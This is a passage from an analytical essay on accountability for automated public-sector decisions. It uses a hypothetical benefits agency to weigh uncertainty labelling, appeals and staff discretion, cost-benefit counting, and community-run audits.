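4. The institution matches its claims and actions to the strength of the evidence, and also considers how much harm is at stake.

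To put this into practice, they suggest a Causal Card, a short document that accompanies a finding when it goes to auditors or managers. The card states the exact claim, the causal model or models behind it, and the important assumptions and omissions. It also records whether the result holds under plausible alternatives, and labels the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The last entry describes how the institution responded.

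The agency's card would list the lawyers' claim as unresolved and give how staff handle documents from abroad as one of the omissions. The forty claimants could point out that omission even if no analyst had thought of it.

Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may emphasise uncertainty to put off a remedy, so "unresolved" can also become an excuse. They argue that when the possible harm is serious, uncertainty can be a reason for precaution. The agency could therefore resume the forty people's payments while it investigates. Resuming them by mistake would lose the agency some money, but a family wrongly left without an income might lose its home.

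Nobody in the study tested the cards with analysts, managers or affected people, so we don't know whether people would drop the warnings less often than they drop other caveats. Zanna and colleagues also have no general rule for deciding which alternative explanations are plausible enough to include. And the agency could avoid the exercise by publishing its error rates without making any claim about causes.

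### Looking beyond the model

If the agency's website had failed to register certificates issued abroad, the model would have worked as its designers intended, and no change to it would have helped the forty claimants. Narayanan argues that researchers should study the whole organisation that makes a decision, which he calls an algorithmic bureaucracy, including the officials who set its policy and the staff who apply it.

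He thinks front-line staff need some discretion because no policy can anticipate every case. His example is Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator. One post showed a Black child with a white family, with the caption "a home is not a home without a pet". Ferguson could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered a message that depended on the picture and the caption together. A caseworker who recognises a foreign certificate but isn't allowed to accept it has much the same problem.

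Discretion doesn't always improve decisions. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm when they overrode its predictions, seemingly because they had information it did not use. He wants researchers to find out how those judges do it and whether better tools could help the others.

Narayanan also wants stronger rights to an explanation and an appeal. A letter could tell each claimant which document was missing, and someone with the power to resume her payments could review her proof. This would help a person whose record is wrong even if the error rates for her group are low. But he says it has been much harder to get institutions to provide such protections than to get them to fix statistical disparities. One reason is that appeals need staff, and institutions often buy these systems to employ fewer people. Some vendors promise full automation and then,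 when mistakes occur, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

Appeals can also hide a pattern. If forty caseworkers each correct one claim, perhaps none of them will realise that the website caused the errors. The agency would have to count successful appeals by cause to find out.

Narayanan's organisational proposals also cover how an agency decides what it wants. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators usually work out what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than by agreeing on their values first. An algorithm usually needs a goal in advance, and if officials can't state one, the engineers may pick whichever goal is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks something like this has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other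 moral considerations without much public debate.

Narayanan suggests that institutions discuss their goals while they build and test a model. The benefits agency could show officials and claimants which people would lose their payments under several versions of its rules, and ask which version they would defend. He presents all this as a research agenda. Some of the studies he cites support parts of the approach, but none tests all of it.

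### Counting what nobody has counted

Although Narayanan criticizes quantification, he also proposes that institutions quantify more. He thinks they put great effort into making predictions accurate but leave other important choices to intuition.

One such choice is how dangerous a defendant has to seem before a court jails him to await trial. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated letting an algorithm choose whom to detain. They found that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They left judges and society to choose between less crime and fewer people in jail.

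That choice is easier to discuss because Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime. The answers may depend on who responds, though, since people who have been in jail know more about what a month there is like.

Narayanan also cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who showed that spending money on helping more people can do more good than spending it on better predictions. Suppose an agency has $1 million for grants of $1,000. If it uses a simple rule, it can help 1,000 people, of whom 600 (60%) are in severe need. If it spends $300,000 on a more accurate model, it can help only 700 people, of whom 560 (80%) might be in severe need. The agency would then help 40 fewer people in severe need, despite the model's greater accuracy.

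Narayanan also suggests measuring how much staff time an algorithm requires for oversight and appeals, which he has seldom seen anyone try to do. If a slightly more accurate model is much harder to explain, the gain in accuracy might not justify the extra time spent on appeals.

He knows these calculations can go wrong. It is hard to put a value on freedom, and a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Opponents of regulation have also long used cost-benefit analysis, because what a rule costs is often easier to count than the good it does. If the faulty website deprived 120 people of benefits each year, and a survey valued the harm to each of them at $1,500, the harm would total $180,000 a year. If preventing it cost $200,000 a year, the calculation would favour leaving the website alone. But the claimants are entitled to their money, and most people would probably say the agency has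 to fix the website anyway.

### Audits by the people affected

In the examples so far, the agency or its researchers decided what to investigate. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes materials that let outsiders decide. The researchers made the toolkit in Seattle with the civil liberties group ACLU of Washington, a Muslim civil rights organisation, and a group that preserves the history of Japanese Americans whom the US government imprisoned during the Second World War.

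The researchers originally planned to help city officials, but their partners persuaded them to write less technical material for community organisers instead. The team then paid three panels of activists to criticise the drafts. The finished material includes a flowchart for recognising an automated decision system, a worksheet for comparing its intended uses with possible misuses, and a list of questions for officials and vendors.

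The questions include whether anyone independent of the manufacturer has tested the system's accuracy, and how its users learn to recognise and correct errors. The partners wanted tough but answerable questions because they hoped to get information, not just embarrass officials. If officials have no answer, the toolkit suggests that the community may not need the technology or could reject it.

A 2017 Seattle law helped by requiring the city to list its surveillance technologies, report on their effects, take public comments and have the city council review each technology. Without such a law, a group of benefit claimants could ask the same questions and get no reply.

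Another obstacle is that even experienced organisers are often unfamiliar with how AI works, which makes its harms harder to challenge, according to the Eticas Foundation, which investigates algorithms with civil society groups. Two guides could help a group of claimants get started. Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* describes its 2026 guide to community-led audits, which covers six cases in four countries over nearly a decade. Amnesty International UK's *New Amnesty toolkit arms activists to hold states and tech giants accountable* announces another, which covers welfare systems.

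There is little evidence that such toolkits work. Krafft and colleagues tested their finished version in a one-hour online meeting in June 2020, on three technologies the team had chosen. The participants found the material easy to use, and two who were already campaigning for state legislation said it would inform their work. This shows that the toolkit made sense to its intended users, but not that it has changed any official's decision.

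Many other schemes invite affected people into a process that someone else runs. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, for example, offers a toolkit based on 18 months of pilots, in which the developers and users of a system consult the people it affects. This may reveal harms early, while they are still easy to prevent. But Widder summarises a common criticism that participants often have no say in the terms of their participation, including what counts as knowledge, and no promise of continued involvement. He adds that people harmed by AI are often not paid to describe the harm, while academics may be paid to collect their accounts.

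The benefits agency might ask a panel of claimants whether the acceptable ratio should be 1.25 or 1.10. A claimant who thinks the agency should not stop anyone's payments before a hearing would have no way to say so. Amsterdam's Participation Council did raise an objection of this kind, but it had no power to stop the pilot.

Community-run audits avoid some of this because the community chooses the question. But the organisations with the time to run one may not represent everyone affected, and the forty people who complained may want different things from the larger number who didn't.

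### Forty files

The agency could begin by reading the forty files, which would take a few days and is compatible with all of these proposals. If the files contain the missing documents, the agency should resume those people's payments, which it can do without knowing whether it has discriminated against a group.

Having learned from the complaints what to count, the agency could then estimate how many other mistakes it still has to find. Suppose it has stopped payments to 600 people born abroad because of missing documents. It picks 100 of their files at random and finds the documents in 20 of them. That suggests about 120 mistakes among the 600, probably between 80 and 170. A similar sample of people born in the country would show whether the website loses everybody's documents or mainly foreign ones.

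After that, the proposals start to conflict. An analyst following Zanna and colleagues might still call the claim of discrimination unresolved, because people born abroad may differ in how they send their documents. A claimants' group might reasonably think it had waited long enough for the agency to admit the obvious. The cost-benefit calculation favours leaving the website as it is, while a proper appeals process would keep returning money to the people the website had failed. If the claimants' own audit concluded that the agency should stop using the model, the agency could still refuse, even if it treated every metric as a diagnostic and filled in every card.

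Asking everyone to be humble can also put those who comply at a disadvantage. Suppose the claimants publish their estimate of 7.7% with a careful account of its uncertainty, and the agency publishes its 5.5% with none. A journalist in a hurry may well trust the agency's figure more. Widder thinks that people who already have power should be the first to give up some of their authority. Here, the agency would have to disclose the uncertainty in its figure before asking the claimants to do the same.
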